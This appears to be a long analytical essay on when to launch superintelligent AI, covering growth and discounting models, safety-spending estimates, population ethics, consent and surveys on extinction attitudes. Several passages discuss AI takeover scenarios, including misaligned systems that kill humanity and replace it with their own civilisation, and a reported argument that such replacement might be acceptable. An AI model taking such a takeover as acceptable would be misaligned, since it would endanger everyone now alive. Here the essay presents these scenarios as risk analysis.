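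Giving later generations more weight can make the planner accept either more or less risk. When the curvature is 1, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable chance of immediate extinction from 45% to 88%. Welfare has no ceiling in this case, so the gap between fast and slow growth keeps widening, and a patient planner gives more weight to the later gains. When the curvature is 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable chance from 0.28% to 0.08%. Welfare then has a ceiling that slow growth eventually comes close to, so a patient planner has less reason to risk extinction for faster growth.

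Growiec and Prettner prefer curvatures above 1, which most studies of individual behaviour support. But they warn that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies may make the decision, and that such people seem unusually willing to take risks. Jones asks in his slides whether entrepreneurs are less risk-averse than others, which would put them near the top of his tables.

### Safety progress and the discount rate

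Houlden adds a possible pause to Jones's first model. During a six-month pause, research lowers the yearly risk of running the AI from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The smaller reduction roughly matches the 10% yearly progress in the worked example. The AI then brings 30% growth.

A pause is worthwhile only when the curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. It raises total welfare by 3.27% in the best case and lowers it by about 0.4% in the unfavourable cases. Low curvature favours the pause because the planner then intends to run the AI for longer, so she benefits more from a safer system. On Jones's rule, she would run it for 80 years with a curvature of 1 and only 5 years with a curvature of 2.

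Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but reported in August 2025 that those figures came from faulty code. The corrected results still include cases in which a pause is best.

One of his footnotes helps to bring discounting into the whole-future timing rule. A 1% yearly chance of extinction has the same effect as a 1% discount rate, because in both cases a unit of welfare next year counts for 0.99 units today. Pure time preference therefore joins the background extinction rate, d, in the whole-future threshold of d/(d + r), which becomes

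p* = (d + ρ)/(d + ρ + r).

In Binder's example, with a starting risk of 50%, a discount rate of 1.5% raises the threshold from about 1% to 13% and shortens the best delay from 38 years to 13.

This version keeps Binder's assumption that welfare before the launch counts for nothing. Suppose instead that a year of human life before the launch is worth a share k of a year after it, and that a successful launch ends the danger of extinction. The threshold is then

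p* = (d + ρ × (1 − k))/(d + ρ + r).

| Pure time preference | Life after launch no better | Twice as good | Vastly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 years | 38 years | 38 years |
| 0.5% a year | 38 years | 26 years | 21 years |
| 1.5% a year | 39 years | 19 years | 13 years |
| 3% a year | 40 years | 14 years | 7 years |

If life after the launch is no better than before, the launch's only benefit is protection from later catastrophes. Most of that benefit is far in the future, so discounting makes the launch slightly less urgent. If life after the launch is much better, an impatient planner wants the improvement sooner, as impatient people now alive did. A discount rate therefore shortens the wait substantially only if the planner expects life after the launch to be much better.

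Curvature limits how high that opinion can be. With a curvature of 2, even infinite consumption would make a year only 7/6 as good as a year today. If wealth were the only improvement and the population stayed the same size, a 1.5% discount rate would reduce the delay from 38 years to 28. Reducing it to 13 would require many more people or new kinds of good life. Houlden reports an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that the limit on how good a year can be may rise as people invent new medicines and other products, since even the richest person of a thousand years ago could not buy what didn't yet exist.

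### Whether to discount later people's welfare

The main argument against pure time preference is that when someone lives has no bearing on how much her life matters. At a rate of 1.5% a year, one death today outweighs about 1,800 deaths in 500 years. Few people would accept the implication that an engineer should bury toxic waste carelessly to save one life now, even if the waste was certain to kill a thousand people in 2526.

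Some reasons for caring less about the future don't involve pure time preference. People in 2526 may be much richer, so an extra dollar would do them less good, but the curvature of the utility function already accounts for that. Humanity may also die out before then, which the background extinction rate accounts for. Growiec and Prettner list shortsightedness and limited rationality among the other things a discount rate may reflect. These might explain how people behave, but they are poor reasons for a benevolent planner to discount the future.

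A better argument for discounting is that the planner may be unable to compare total welfare without it. If humanity lasts forever and every year counts equally, total welfare is infinite both with and without AI, so she can't use the totals to decide which is better. Something similar happens in some of Growiec and Prettner's cases with low curvature and a low discount rate, which they mark "not defined". A constant background risk of extinction would solve the problem by making humanity's expected future finite (1,000 years if the risk is 0.1% a year). But the problem returns if a successful launch removes that risk completely. The whole-future rule avoids it by comparing chances of survival instead of totals.

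Treating all generations equally can also seem to demand too much of people now alive. By the trade-off between risk and delay in "Astronomical Waste", reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would justify delaying a cure for cancer by ten years. Someone who finds this absurd may want to discount future welfare, but a rate high enough to avoid the conclusion would also give almost no weight to the people of 2526, including in cases like the engineer's, where the harm to them is certain. Even without discounting, the optimal delay in the AI example is 38 years rather than millions of years, because waiting is itself dangerous.

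Parents who care most about their children and less about each later generation have a further reason to discount. In the previous section's dynastic example, a mother's concern for her descendants faded at about 1.7% a year. This is a reasonable account of what one person may care about, but it is less convincing for a planner who acts for everyone, since people born in 500 years will also be somebody's children.

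Houlden's account of Jones's richer model separates two discount rates. Individuals may discount their own later years at one rate, which economists can infer from their market behaviour, while the planner discounts later generations at another, which could be zero. The two rates can have opposite effects on timing. Discounting their own later years gives people now alive a reason to wait longer, unless they expect life after the launch to be much better. When the planner discounts other people's welfare, the delay that is best for the whole future shrinks if life after the launch is even slightly better. Someone who discounts her own later years but thinks all generations matter equally may therefore have two reasons to wait.

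### Growing through a dangerous period

Faster growth might protect later generations. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper, "Existential Risk and Growth", that humanity may be in a "time of perils". In Bostrom's summary, people are advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disasters. Faster growth would end this dangerous period sooner, and could improve humanity's long-run chances of survival even if it raised the risk for a while.

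Growiec and Prettner give the formula behind the argument. The yearly chance of extinction is proportional to

C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is consumption and H is the stock of "safety goods", meaning whatever protects humanity from catastrophe. Consumption makes the world more dangerous at a strength of ε, and safety goods make it less dangerous at a strength of β. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they put more effort into safety. The danger first rises and then falls.

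Suppose a society faces a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction while in the dangerous stage, and takes 100 years to grow out of it. Its total risk is 39%. If it grows twice as fast and gets through in 50 years, the total falls to 22%.

The argument depends on several conditions. The danger has to depend on how rich a society is, not on how fast it changes. If each new invention carried a fixed risk, making them twice as fast would leave the total risk unchanged. Safety also has to grow fast enough, since the yearly danger falls only if β times the growth rate of safety goods exceeds ε times the growth rate of consumption. Finally, people have to be willing and able to pay for protection, and Growiec and Prettner note that this condition could fail if people can't coordinate.

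In a later version, Aschenbrenner and Trammell replace safety goods with the share of output that people hold back from consumption to reduce the risk. Growiec and Prettner report that, in this version, humanity survives in the long run only if the share of output it consumes falls towards zero fast enough. Consumption could still rise if output grew faster than the share shrank, but holding back nearly all output would be a much larger commitment to safety than any society has made.

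The argument applies poorly to a launch of superintelligence, because the risk is concentrated at one moment. Faster growth reduces the dangers that accumulate before the launch, but it may also bring the launch forward without speeding up safety research. In the worked example, launching after five years instead of ten raises the probability of catastrophe from 17% to 30%. Growiec and Prettner add that if AI systems are in control after the launch and their goals can no longer change, nobody may respond to a growing danger by investing in safety, and without such investment extinction eventually becomes certain.

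### Spending on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much it is worth spending to make it safer, rather than when to launch it. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's yearly output per head of about $85,000.

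In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. A selfish planner, who counts only people now alive, spends 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

In the altruistic version, Jones adds a future population the same size as today's. He values each new life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old American, so the loss from extinction triples. This is equivalent to a weight on the future, w, of 2 in the mixed model, except that the unit here is an ordinary remaining life rather than one of 1,400 years.

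| | People now alive only | With modest altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Best yearly spending in the baseline | 15.8% of output | 29.5% of output |
| Extinction risk that remains | 0.67% | 0.56% |
| Average best spending across simulations | 8.1% of output | 18.4% of output |
| Simulations in which no spending is best | 33% | 15% |
| Simulations in which at least 1% of output is best | 65% | 84% |

The simulations vary the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of a life and the length of the period. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. If the baseline risk were 0.2% instead of 1%, for example, the selfish planner would spend nothing, while the altruistic one would still find some spending worthwhile. Concern for later generations makes the clearest difference when the risk is too small to justify spending for the sake of people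 alive today.

Jones concludes from the selfish column that a government could justify large safety budgets without settling any argument about future generations. The percentages are less certain than this conclusion, since nobody knows how much of the risk a year's output would remove if spent on safety. If spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk, the best selfish budget would fall from 15.8% to 5.9%.

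In the baseline of Jones's model, altruism toward later generations almost doubles the budget for reducing extinction risk but lowers the risk by only another tenth of a percentage point. Spending can remove at most half of the original 1% risk. For a planner who gave later generations far more weight, further spending would soon stop helping, and the planner would want to know whether more time could remove the remaining risk. The model can't be used to answer this because its launch date is fixed.

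## Arguments over whether future people's welfare favours delay

The models so far take the weight on later generations' welfare as an input. Choosing a zero, modest or overwhelming weight is a question for moral philosophy, and the choice can change the best length of delay by decades.

### People who may never exist

If a launch kills everyone, the people who would have lived in later centuries will never exist. On a strict person-affecting view, this is not a further loss, because someone who never exists has not lost anything. On this view, the missing generations give no reason to delay a launch. In the 1970s, the philosopher Jan Narveson described this attitude as favouring making people happy while being neutral about making happy people. In the forum debate over Bostrom's paper, one defender argued that creating new happy people while others suffer is not obviously the altruistic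 thing to do.

The best reply applies the same reasoning to miserable lives. Suppose a launch would lead to billions of people being born into constant agony. By that reasoning, the launch would not make any of them worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed. Yet almost everyone would think their misery a strong reason against it. Most defenders of person-affecting views therefore accept an asymmetry, in which a possible person's misery counts against creating her but her happiness does not count in favour. They often explain this by saying that a miserable person exists and can complain, while a happy person who was never created cannot.

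The asymmetry can give a reason in favour of a launch that kills everyone. Any long future will probably include some miserable lives, and if these count against the future while happy lives never count for it, such a launch has the merit of preventing them. Defenders can avoid this awkward consequence by letting happy lives cancel out miserable ones without giving a reason to create people. A thriving future is then neutral and a miserable one is bad, so future people's welfare supports delay only if delay makes a miserable future less likely.

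Another version counts everyone who will in fact exist, whenever they live. Whether delay is justified can then depend on which option is chosen. If a government waits and the launch succeeds, later generations exist, and their happiness can justify the wait. If it launches at once and fails, those generations never exist, so the happiness they would have had does not count against launching. This version therefore gives little guidance to a decision-maker who does not yet know what she will do.

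A different problem arises if humanity survives a hurried launch but ends up worse off than it would have after a later one. Suppose people born after the hurried launch have lives that are worth living but poor and closely policed, whereas people born after ten more years of preparation would have been rich and free. A woman born in 2080 cannot say the hurry harmed her, because if people had waited, her parents would probably have had different children or never met. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He proposed that if the same number of people would live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead.

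Parfit's principle gives a reason to delay if future people would then have better lives, but it does not apply to extinction, because there would be no second group of future people to compare with the first. Someone could accept the principle and still be neutral about whether there are any future people.

This combination is hard to hold consistently, as John Broome argued in his 2004 book *Weighing Lives*. If an empty future is as good as a fairly happy one and as good as a very happy one, then the two happy futures must be equally good, but the very happy one is better. A neutral person can reply that an empty future is neither better than, worse than nor equal to a happy one. But a ten-year delay both loses lives now and makes a populated future more likely. If she cannot rank a populated future against an empty one, she may be unable to rank the delay against an immediate launch either.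 Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can keep a definite loss from making an outcome worse overall. Neutrality about future people therefore supports an early launch less strongly than it first seems to.

If every possible life counts and welfare adds up, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Some philosophers avoid it by counting only lives above a decent level, or by giving less weight to additional lives as the population grows. As long as the future is good, the choice among these theories has little effect on the whole-future launch date, which depends on the background extinction rate and the pace of safety research. The size of the future population matters only when somebody weighs future people against the living.

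### Two deals

One commenter on Bostrom's paper tried to show that its results no longer hold if we care even slightly about later generations. The commenter compared two deals, a gamble and a sacrifice. In the gamble, a launch has probability R of killing everyone, and if it doesn't, everyone lives for centuries. In the sacrifice, the launch is certain to kill a share R of humanity, and the rest live for centuries.

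These deals are equally good if only the life-years of people alive now count, but anyone who cares at all about later generations should think the gamble is worse, because it may leave no survivors. The commenter considers the sacrifice plainly horrible and concludes that the gamble must be unacceptable too.

The argument also applies at risks less extreme than the 97% break-even figure. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, the rule for people now alive favours launching once the risk reaches 32%. The matching sacrifice would kill about 2.6 billion of today's 8.2 billion people. The commenter also allowed for objections to how the victims are selected. The victims can be chosen at random if unequal danger seems unfair, and the lottery can select whole groups of relatives and friends if separating families seems cruel.

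Parfit had made a similar comparison in *Reasons and Persons* between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people would probably see the larger difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because only the war that kills everyone ends human history.

Bostrom replied to the commenter that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if every measured consequence is the same. He also pointed out that a lottery gives people equal chances but radically unequal results. Some egalitarians object to such results, especially when they don't depend on people's own choices. The commenter did not think this undermined the argument.

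Bostrom's reply does weaken the comparison between the sacrifice and the gamble. People may find the sacrifice horrible because somebody selects victims and kills them, and nobody does that in the gamble. But suppose a company puts a new drug in the water supply that will give most people centuries of life and kill the third of humanity who have an undetectable allergy to it. The company has not selected victims, yet most people would still think it had done something terrible. So intentional killing does not explain all of people's horror at the sacrifice.

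The sacrifice is still unequal, though, and that may outweigh a slight concern for the future. If the survivors rebuild, the only loss is the victims' own lives. The gamble carries the same expected loss for living people and also puts the whole future at risk, so its total expected loss is 1 + w times as large, where w is the weight given to the future relative to living people. If w is 0.03, the gamble is only 3% worse, and a modest dislike of unequal outcomes could lead someone to prefer it, whereas if w is 1, the gamble is twice as bad.

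### If AI systems replaced humanity

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that extinction by AI need not leave the future empty. AI systems that killed everyone could build a civilisation of their own, whose members might have welfare, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone might end all civilisation on Earth. An impartial utilitarian cares how well beings' lives go, whatever their species or the material they are made of. The writer concludes that concern for total future welfare does not clearly favour delay, and that the usual argument for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species.

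The writer compares replacement by AI to the ordinary succession of generations, in which everyone alive also dies and newcomers take over. The writer accepts that human extinction would be a disaster for everyone alive at the time. The writer also leaves open a utilitarian argument for delay, but says it needs evidence about the welfare or goals of future AI systems that advocates rarely provide. Bostrom's case for an early launch does not rely on the writer's argument, and Häggström notes that Bostrom has not joined the people who would welcome humanity's replacement.

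The whole-future rule can include the challenge. Let f be the expected value of the future after a failed launch, as a fraction of its value after a successful one. The models so far set f at zero. The launch threshold becomes

p* = d / [(1 − f) × (d + r)].

With a starting risk of 50%, safety progress of 10% a year and a background extinction rate of 0.1%, this gives the following delays.

| Future after a failed launch | f | Launch threshold | Best delay |
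|---|---|---|---|
| As good as after a success | 1 | None | Launch now |
| Nine-tenths as good | 0.9 | 9.4% | 16 years |
| Half as good | 0.5 | 1.9% | 31 years |
| Worth nothing | 0 | 0.9% | 38 years |
| As bad as a success is good | −1 | 0.5% | 44 years |
| Ten times as bad as a success is good | −10 | 0.09% | 60 years |

Proponents of the challenge therefore have to establish a good deal to change the answer much. If there is an even chance that the successors would either have lives as good as ours or feel nothing, f is 0.5, and the best delay shortens by only seven years. Even an f of 1 would not make an immediate launch best overall, because living people would still lose their lives if the launch failed. In the worked case, the interests of living people alone favour waiting about nine years.

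The writer thinks we know too little to say whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than a human one, and recommends suspending judgement. But a decision about delay requires at least a rough estimate of f. That estimate could be high if AI systems might have far richer lives than people do. A successful launch could also lead to a world where many such systems live alongside humans, so waiting would not necessarily sacrifice their welfare.

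Critics in the same discussion doubted that the successors would have welfare. An AI system may pursue goals without feeling anything, and they thought it an open question whether such goals matter morally. The writer replied that many effective altruists believe consciousness depends on what a system computes rather than what it is made of, which would make conscious AI likely.

Other critics doubted the successors' values. One contributor to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, another discussion on the forum, thinks the kinds of beings that exist may matter much more than their number. This contributor cares about what they themselves would value after careful reflection, and sees a moderate argument that other humans would reach similar conclusions if they reflected too. The writer replies to such objections that developers will train AI systems on human data, so the systems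 will not have arbitrary goals. That is a fair point about AI systems in general, but the successors in this scenario have killed eight billion people, which is evidence that their training did not pass on much concern for others' welfare.

Some critics value human continuity for its own sake. One said that a human civilisation is worth more than an AI civilisation that killed everyone, apart from any difference in welfare. Another argued that people alive today have no right to hand their inheritance to machines, because they have inherited obligations from earlier generations and owe something to the next few. The writer compared this view to that of a nationalist who values the nation above its people.

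To test the value of continuity, the writer imagined a choice between giving everyone a hundred years of utopia followed by painless extinction, and giving them two hellish years followed by painful death and replacement by new humans. The writer suspects that most people would choose utopia. Even if they would, their choice would show only that continuity is not worth everyone alive losing a hundred good years and suffering two hellish ones. Someone who chose utopia could still accept a ten-year delay for the sake of continuity.

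### Uncertain effects and certain deaths

If the future's total welfare is in doubt, the deaths of living people matter more to the argument. The same writer supposes that a ten-year pause would halve a 2% risk of extinction. About 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during the pause, while everyone's risk would fall by one percentage point. The pause would do people now alive more harm than good if a successful launch would have saved most of those who died. To accept it, a planner would need to value humanity's future at about seven times the long lives of everyone now alive, or about 15 times if f were 0.5.

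One opponent agreed that a pause removing less than about one percentage point of risk a year is hard to justify by the interests of living people alone, but expected a pause to remove considerably more. This disagreement is about the values of p0 and r rather than moral philosophy.

A broader objection is that nobody can predict the distant future. Some people argue that the deaths from delay are nearly certain, while its effects in a million years are speculative, and that speculative benefits should not outweigh definite harm to billions of people. This objection is strong against policies that need a long chain of events to go as planned. Extinction is different because it is permanent. If everybody dies, we can know without a detailed forecast that there will be no human generations in the year 3000. The deaths from delay are also less certain than the objection assumes, because an early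 launch would prevent them only through medicine that does not yet exist.

Multiplying small risks by enormous populations is harder to defend. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing today's eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Using Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10^16 people who might live on Earth in future raises the figure to ten billion. Estimates that include space settlement are so large that even a risk of 10^−30 would imply trillions of expected deaths. Häggström observes that nobody who took such calculations literally could cross a street.

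Häggström sees much to recommend longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important things about our choices. But he now considers it an impractical detour when arguing for action on AI, since AI might kill everyone now alive within a few years. He has also declined to offer a calculation about a world with superintelligent AI, because he thinks a reliable model is infeasible and an unreliable one would only make the argument look more precise than it is.

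When the risk is 50% or 10%, the case for waiting does not depend on tiny probabilities. Worries about such probabilities apply only to the last years before the 38-year date. Those years of delay add so little to humanity's chances that a planner who distrusts small differences could skip them.

Concern for the future can also count against delay. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that people should consider the astronomical loss from never having advanced AI as well as the harm it might do. Bostrom warns that the stigma and bureaucracy of a pause could lead to AI being given up permanently. Suppose each year of delay carries a 1% chance of becoming permanent, and that a permanent ban would be as great a loss as extinction. Under the whole-future rule, this chance adds to the background extinction rate, and the best delay falls from 38 years to 16. If a permanent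 ban would be a smaller loss, the best delay would fall by less. Delay is therefore worth more to future generations if the people who impose it can also end it.

### Futures worse than extinction

If outcomes are judged by the number of survivors, any launch that leaves humanity alive counts as a success. Counting life-years is worse, because centuries of misery then count as a benefit to the person who suffers them. The commenter who raised the danger of lasting servitude thought its most likely cause was AI that works as its owners intend. If a few people controlled such systems, they would no longer need anyone else's labour or consent, and nobody could overthrow them.

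Another commenter replied that this removes the usual economic motive for servitude, because machines would do every job better. The first commenter was more worried about the pleasure of dominating others, which does not depend on needing their work. Some participants hoped that a few generous rulers would provide for the powerless. Others doubted that this would help people under a crueller ruler, and one pointed to how humans treat farm animals. Neither side can quantify the danger, but medicine that extends life by centuries would also let a tyrant prolong people's suffering for that long.

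A participant in *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, another discussion of the paper, suggests describing the danger as the permanent, total victory of one's political enemies. The participant thinks that people can easily imagine this outcome, but that it is not the worst one possible.

The timing models can include such outcomes. Let x be the chance that a launch leaves everyone alive but in misery, and suppose that each year of that life is v times as bad as a year after a successful launch is good. The combined risk is then

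p + (1 + v) × x.

Suppose a launch today in the worked case also has a 10% chance of leaving everyone in misery, with a v of 1. The combined risk rises from 50% to 70%. If safety work removes a tenth of that risk each year, the best delay for people now alive grows from 9.4 years to 12.6. With a v of 5, the best delay is about 17 years. The bottom rows of the table above show the corresponding effect on the whole-future rule when every failed launch leads to a terrible future.

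The assumption that the risks of extinction and tyranny fall together may be wrong. Research that makes AI obey its owners could reduce the chance of extinction while raising the chance of tyranny. Moving one percentage point from p to x would then increase the combined risk by v points. A delay spent only on technical control might therefore make a launch worse, while one spent on limiting who can control AI could be worth much more than its effect on extinction risk alone. Political changes during the delay also matter, since a free society could become less free.

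Bostrom notes that misaligned AI might not kill everyone, so the highest acceptable chance of misalignment could be higher than that of extinction. This is true only if life under misaligned AI would be worth living.

The danger of a permanent tyranny also narrows the disagreement between moral views. Most people who give no weight to the happiness of possible people do count their misery, so they would have a reason to wait for the sake of the unborn if waiting made such a tyranny less likely.

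### Consent

These arguments are all about which outcome is best, but Häggström also considers who is entitled to take the risk. He imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5. Unlike the driver, the AI company does not know the probability of disaster, may be endangering eight billion people instead of four, and has not asked them. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman a stronger duty to hold back.

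The argument is that nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without their agreement, and that launching advanced AI would expose everyone to such a risk. If this is right, a launch without consent is wrong even if it would raise the life expectancy of everyone alive. The conclusion does not depend on any view about future people.

Refusal is easy in the taxi example because the passengers would gain only five minutes. Bostrom's comparison with surgery suggests a version in which a passenger has more to gain. If a grandmother in the back seat is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal, she may want the driver to jump it while her healthy grandson does not. Asking for their consent would reveal this disagreement but not settle it.

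Häggström recognises that consent on this scale is difficult, because a patient can refuse an operation, but if every person on Earth could veto a technology that affects everyone, hardly any such technology would go ahead. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that anything less than an individual veto should not be called informed consent, because some people could not opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical concept does not fit and asks instead for collective democratic consent, which would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström sets the threshold at a solid majority of the world's population and criticises Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent. A participant in the forum discussion answered a similar complaint by saying that the patient still makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis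 of the risks can help her make it.

A more serious objection is that people do not consent to dying during a delay either. A man with a fatal illness might say that a ban takes away his only chance of survival. Häggström could reply that exposing someone to a new danger is worse than failing to rescue him. Bostrom relies on a similar distinction when he contrasts killing by lottery with allowing technological progress to continue. He describes a launch as something that people allow, while Häggström describes it as something a company does to everybody else. Häggström's description seems more accurate when a single developer deliberately launches a system, but it fits less well when many firms each add a small part of the danger.

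Consenting to the risk of one launch would not mean consenting to the risk of a series of them. Häggström discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%. If developers accepted a 2% risk for each new model, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases.

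People who have not been born cannot vote. If a launch kills everyone, they will never exist, so nobody can say that it put them at risk without their agreement. A consent requirement protects later generations only if living voters care about them or appoint someone to speak for them. It might still lead to a longer delay than living voters would choose for themselves, because it takes time to inform and persuade most of the world.

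### Acting when unsure which view is right

Many people find both sides partly convincing. They could decide by following whichever moral view seems most likely to be true. In the worked case, someone who is 51% confident that only people now alive count would wait 9.4 years, and someone who is 49% confident would wait 38. Such a small difference in confidence hardly seems enough to justify 28 more years of deaths.

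Another way is to weigh each view by its probability and the stakes it implies. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that the future should count, and that if it should, humanity's survival is worth ten times her own long life. Her effective w is 1, and the best delay is about 16 years. But if survival would be worth a million times her own life, even a 1% chance that the future should count gives a w of 10,000 and a best delay of nearly 38 years. A view she thinks is almost certainly false would then determine her choice, merely because it implies the largest stakes. It is also unclear how to measure the stakes of two moral views on a common scale.

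A moral parliament is meant to avoid this. One imagines delegates for each moral view, in proportion to how likely the view is to be true, and asks what they would agree on. Bostrom used the idea to defend his paper. He said the person-affecting view may be "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'" whose implications are worth working out separately, though he would not argue that the view is correct.

A compromise can be modelled as a bargain between two sides with equal power, one seeking to maximise the life expectancy of people now alive and the other humanity's chance of survival. Under a standard solution, they choose the launch date that maximises the product of their gains relative to having no agreement. They settle on a delay of about 13 years if the launch would otherwise be immediate, and 14 or 15 years if it would otherwise never happen. With a 13-year delay, the life expectancy of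 people now alive is about 890 years, compared with a maximum of 910, and humanity's chance of survival is 86%, compared with a maximum of 95%.

The delegates could do better by bargaining over more than the date. Those who speak for people now alive mainly want to prevent deaths during the wait. They might accept a longer delay in return for a large programme of research on ageing, which would reduce the number of deaths in each further year of waiting.

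Some readers doubted that Bostrom's parliament was working properly. One joked that a coalition of egoism, person-affecting altruism and intellectual curiosity had staged a coup, since cooperative delegates would have asked for more warnings about how people might misuse the paper. Studying one view at a time, such as the interests of people now alive, can also miss compromises between views. Waiting slightly past the date that is best for those people would do them almost no harm, so a delegate with only a small share of the votes could move the date by several years.

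## Surveys and experiments on concern for future generations

How much living people care about future generations is an empirical question that philosophers can only guess at. Parfit guessed that most people would disagree with him and think the deaths of the first 99% of people a greater loss than the deaths of the last 1%, which would end humanity.

### How bad people think extinction would be

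Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his guess on 1,251 British adults. Some of them ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked extinction worst were then asked which step was worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to 100%. Only 23% of them chose the second step. It adds only a quarter as many deaths as the first, so people who choose it think extinction is uniquely bad.

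Other respondents saw altered versions. In one the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people and go on to a long future. In a fourth, survivors' descendants would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and ran two of the versions with 196 Oxford students.

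| Version | Share of British adults who found extinction uniquely bad | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, with no further detail | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Deaths of zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Deaths, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Deaths, with a utopian future for survivors | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and forget what comes later. When nobody dies, or when someone mentions the future, more people think that the end of humanity matters apart from the harm to those alive at the time. The sterility version resembles Habryka's infertile world. More than four in five respondents in both countries ranked universal sterility as the worst outcome, which fits his prediction that people would call it a catastrophe. But fewer than half thought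 that going from partial to universal sterility was worse than going from none to partial, and among Americans the increase over the version in which people die could be due to chance.

Besides changing the quality of the future, the utopian version told respondents that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some of them may have been reacting to that loss. The percentages also leave out everyone who gave a different ranking, including a third of the Oxford students who saw the plain version. Counting everyone excluded as not finding extinction uniquely bad lowers the British share in the utopian version from 77% to 67%, still a clear majority.

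Supporters of superintelligence promise something like this utopia, so the higher figures may better reflect the views of people who believe that promise. Many people may not believe it. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, the average respondent expected the future to be about as good as the present.

Even people who find extinction uniquely bad may give the future only a modest weight. If the lives of everyone now alive are worth 1 and humanity's future is worth F, the loss is 0.8 in the first step and 0.2 + F in the second, assuming that losses add up and survivors eventually recover completely. The second loss is worse whenever F is above 0.6. F is measured against ordinary remaining lives of about 40 years, while the weight on the future, w, is measured against 1,400-year lives. An F of 0.6 therefore corresponds to a w of only about 0.02, which would lengthen the best delay in the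 worked case by two months. For someone who discounts her own later years at 3% but not humanity's survival, the same F corresponds to a w of 0.34, and the best delay grows from 11 years to 15. The experiment shows whether a person's F is above or below 0.6, but not by how much.

Schubert and colleagues also put the plain question to people who had named preventing existential catastrophes as their most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that the answer is somewhat connected to what people do, although many in this group probably already knew Parfit's argument.

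### Extinction against other priorities

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China whether extinction in the next century would be good, bad or neither. They did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%. In each of three samples, 66% to 70% said bad, a little below the 78% in the earlier American study, and 7% to 9% said good. A duty to protect future generations was among the reasons Americans endorsed most strongly.

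The priority respondents gave to preventing extinction depended on the question. When asked about no other issue, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that preventing extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median respondent thought 11% of the world's income should go towards it. When another 251 Americans ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

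The median American in these two samples put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%. The median respondent in the first sample said the chance would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to become the top priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. The 30% and 40% figures don't show how much risk people would accept, because someone can refuse to take a 1% risk of extinction whatever the benefit and still think that hospitals should come first in the budget.

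The figures also change easily. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a threat to a city of one million people. This lowered the chance of human extinction that they required from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not change how they ranked extinction against other problems. A 10-to-15-minute training in multiplying probabilities by stakes did not change priorities either. So the probability a person states may be a poor guide to the choice they would make.

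### Whether more happy people make the world better

Most respondents don't seem to share Narveson's neutrality about creating happy people. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people whose lives are neither good nor bad, and then to imagine adding one person. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 means no change, respondents rated adding an extremely happy person 5.1 on average and adding an extremely unhappy person 3.1. The two effects were about equal in size, so the average answer conflicts with the asymmetry that most defenders of person-affecting views accept.

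In a second study, with 369 Americans, the effects were larger when the new person entered an empty world than when they entered one with ten billion people. Caviola and colleagues also describe an earlier study by the economist Dean Spears about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of respondents thought both a happy life and a miserable one would be relevant to the decision, while only 15% thought only a miserable one would be.

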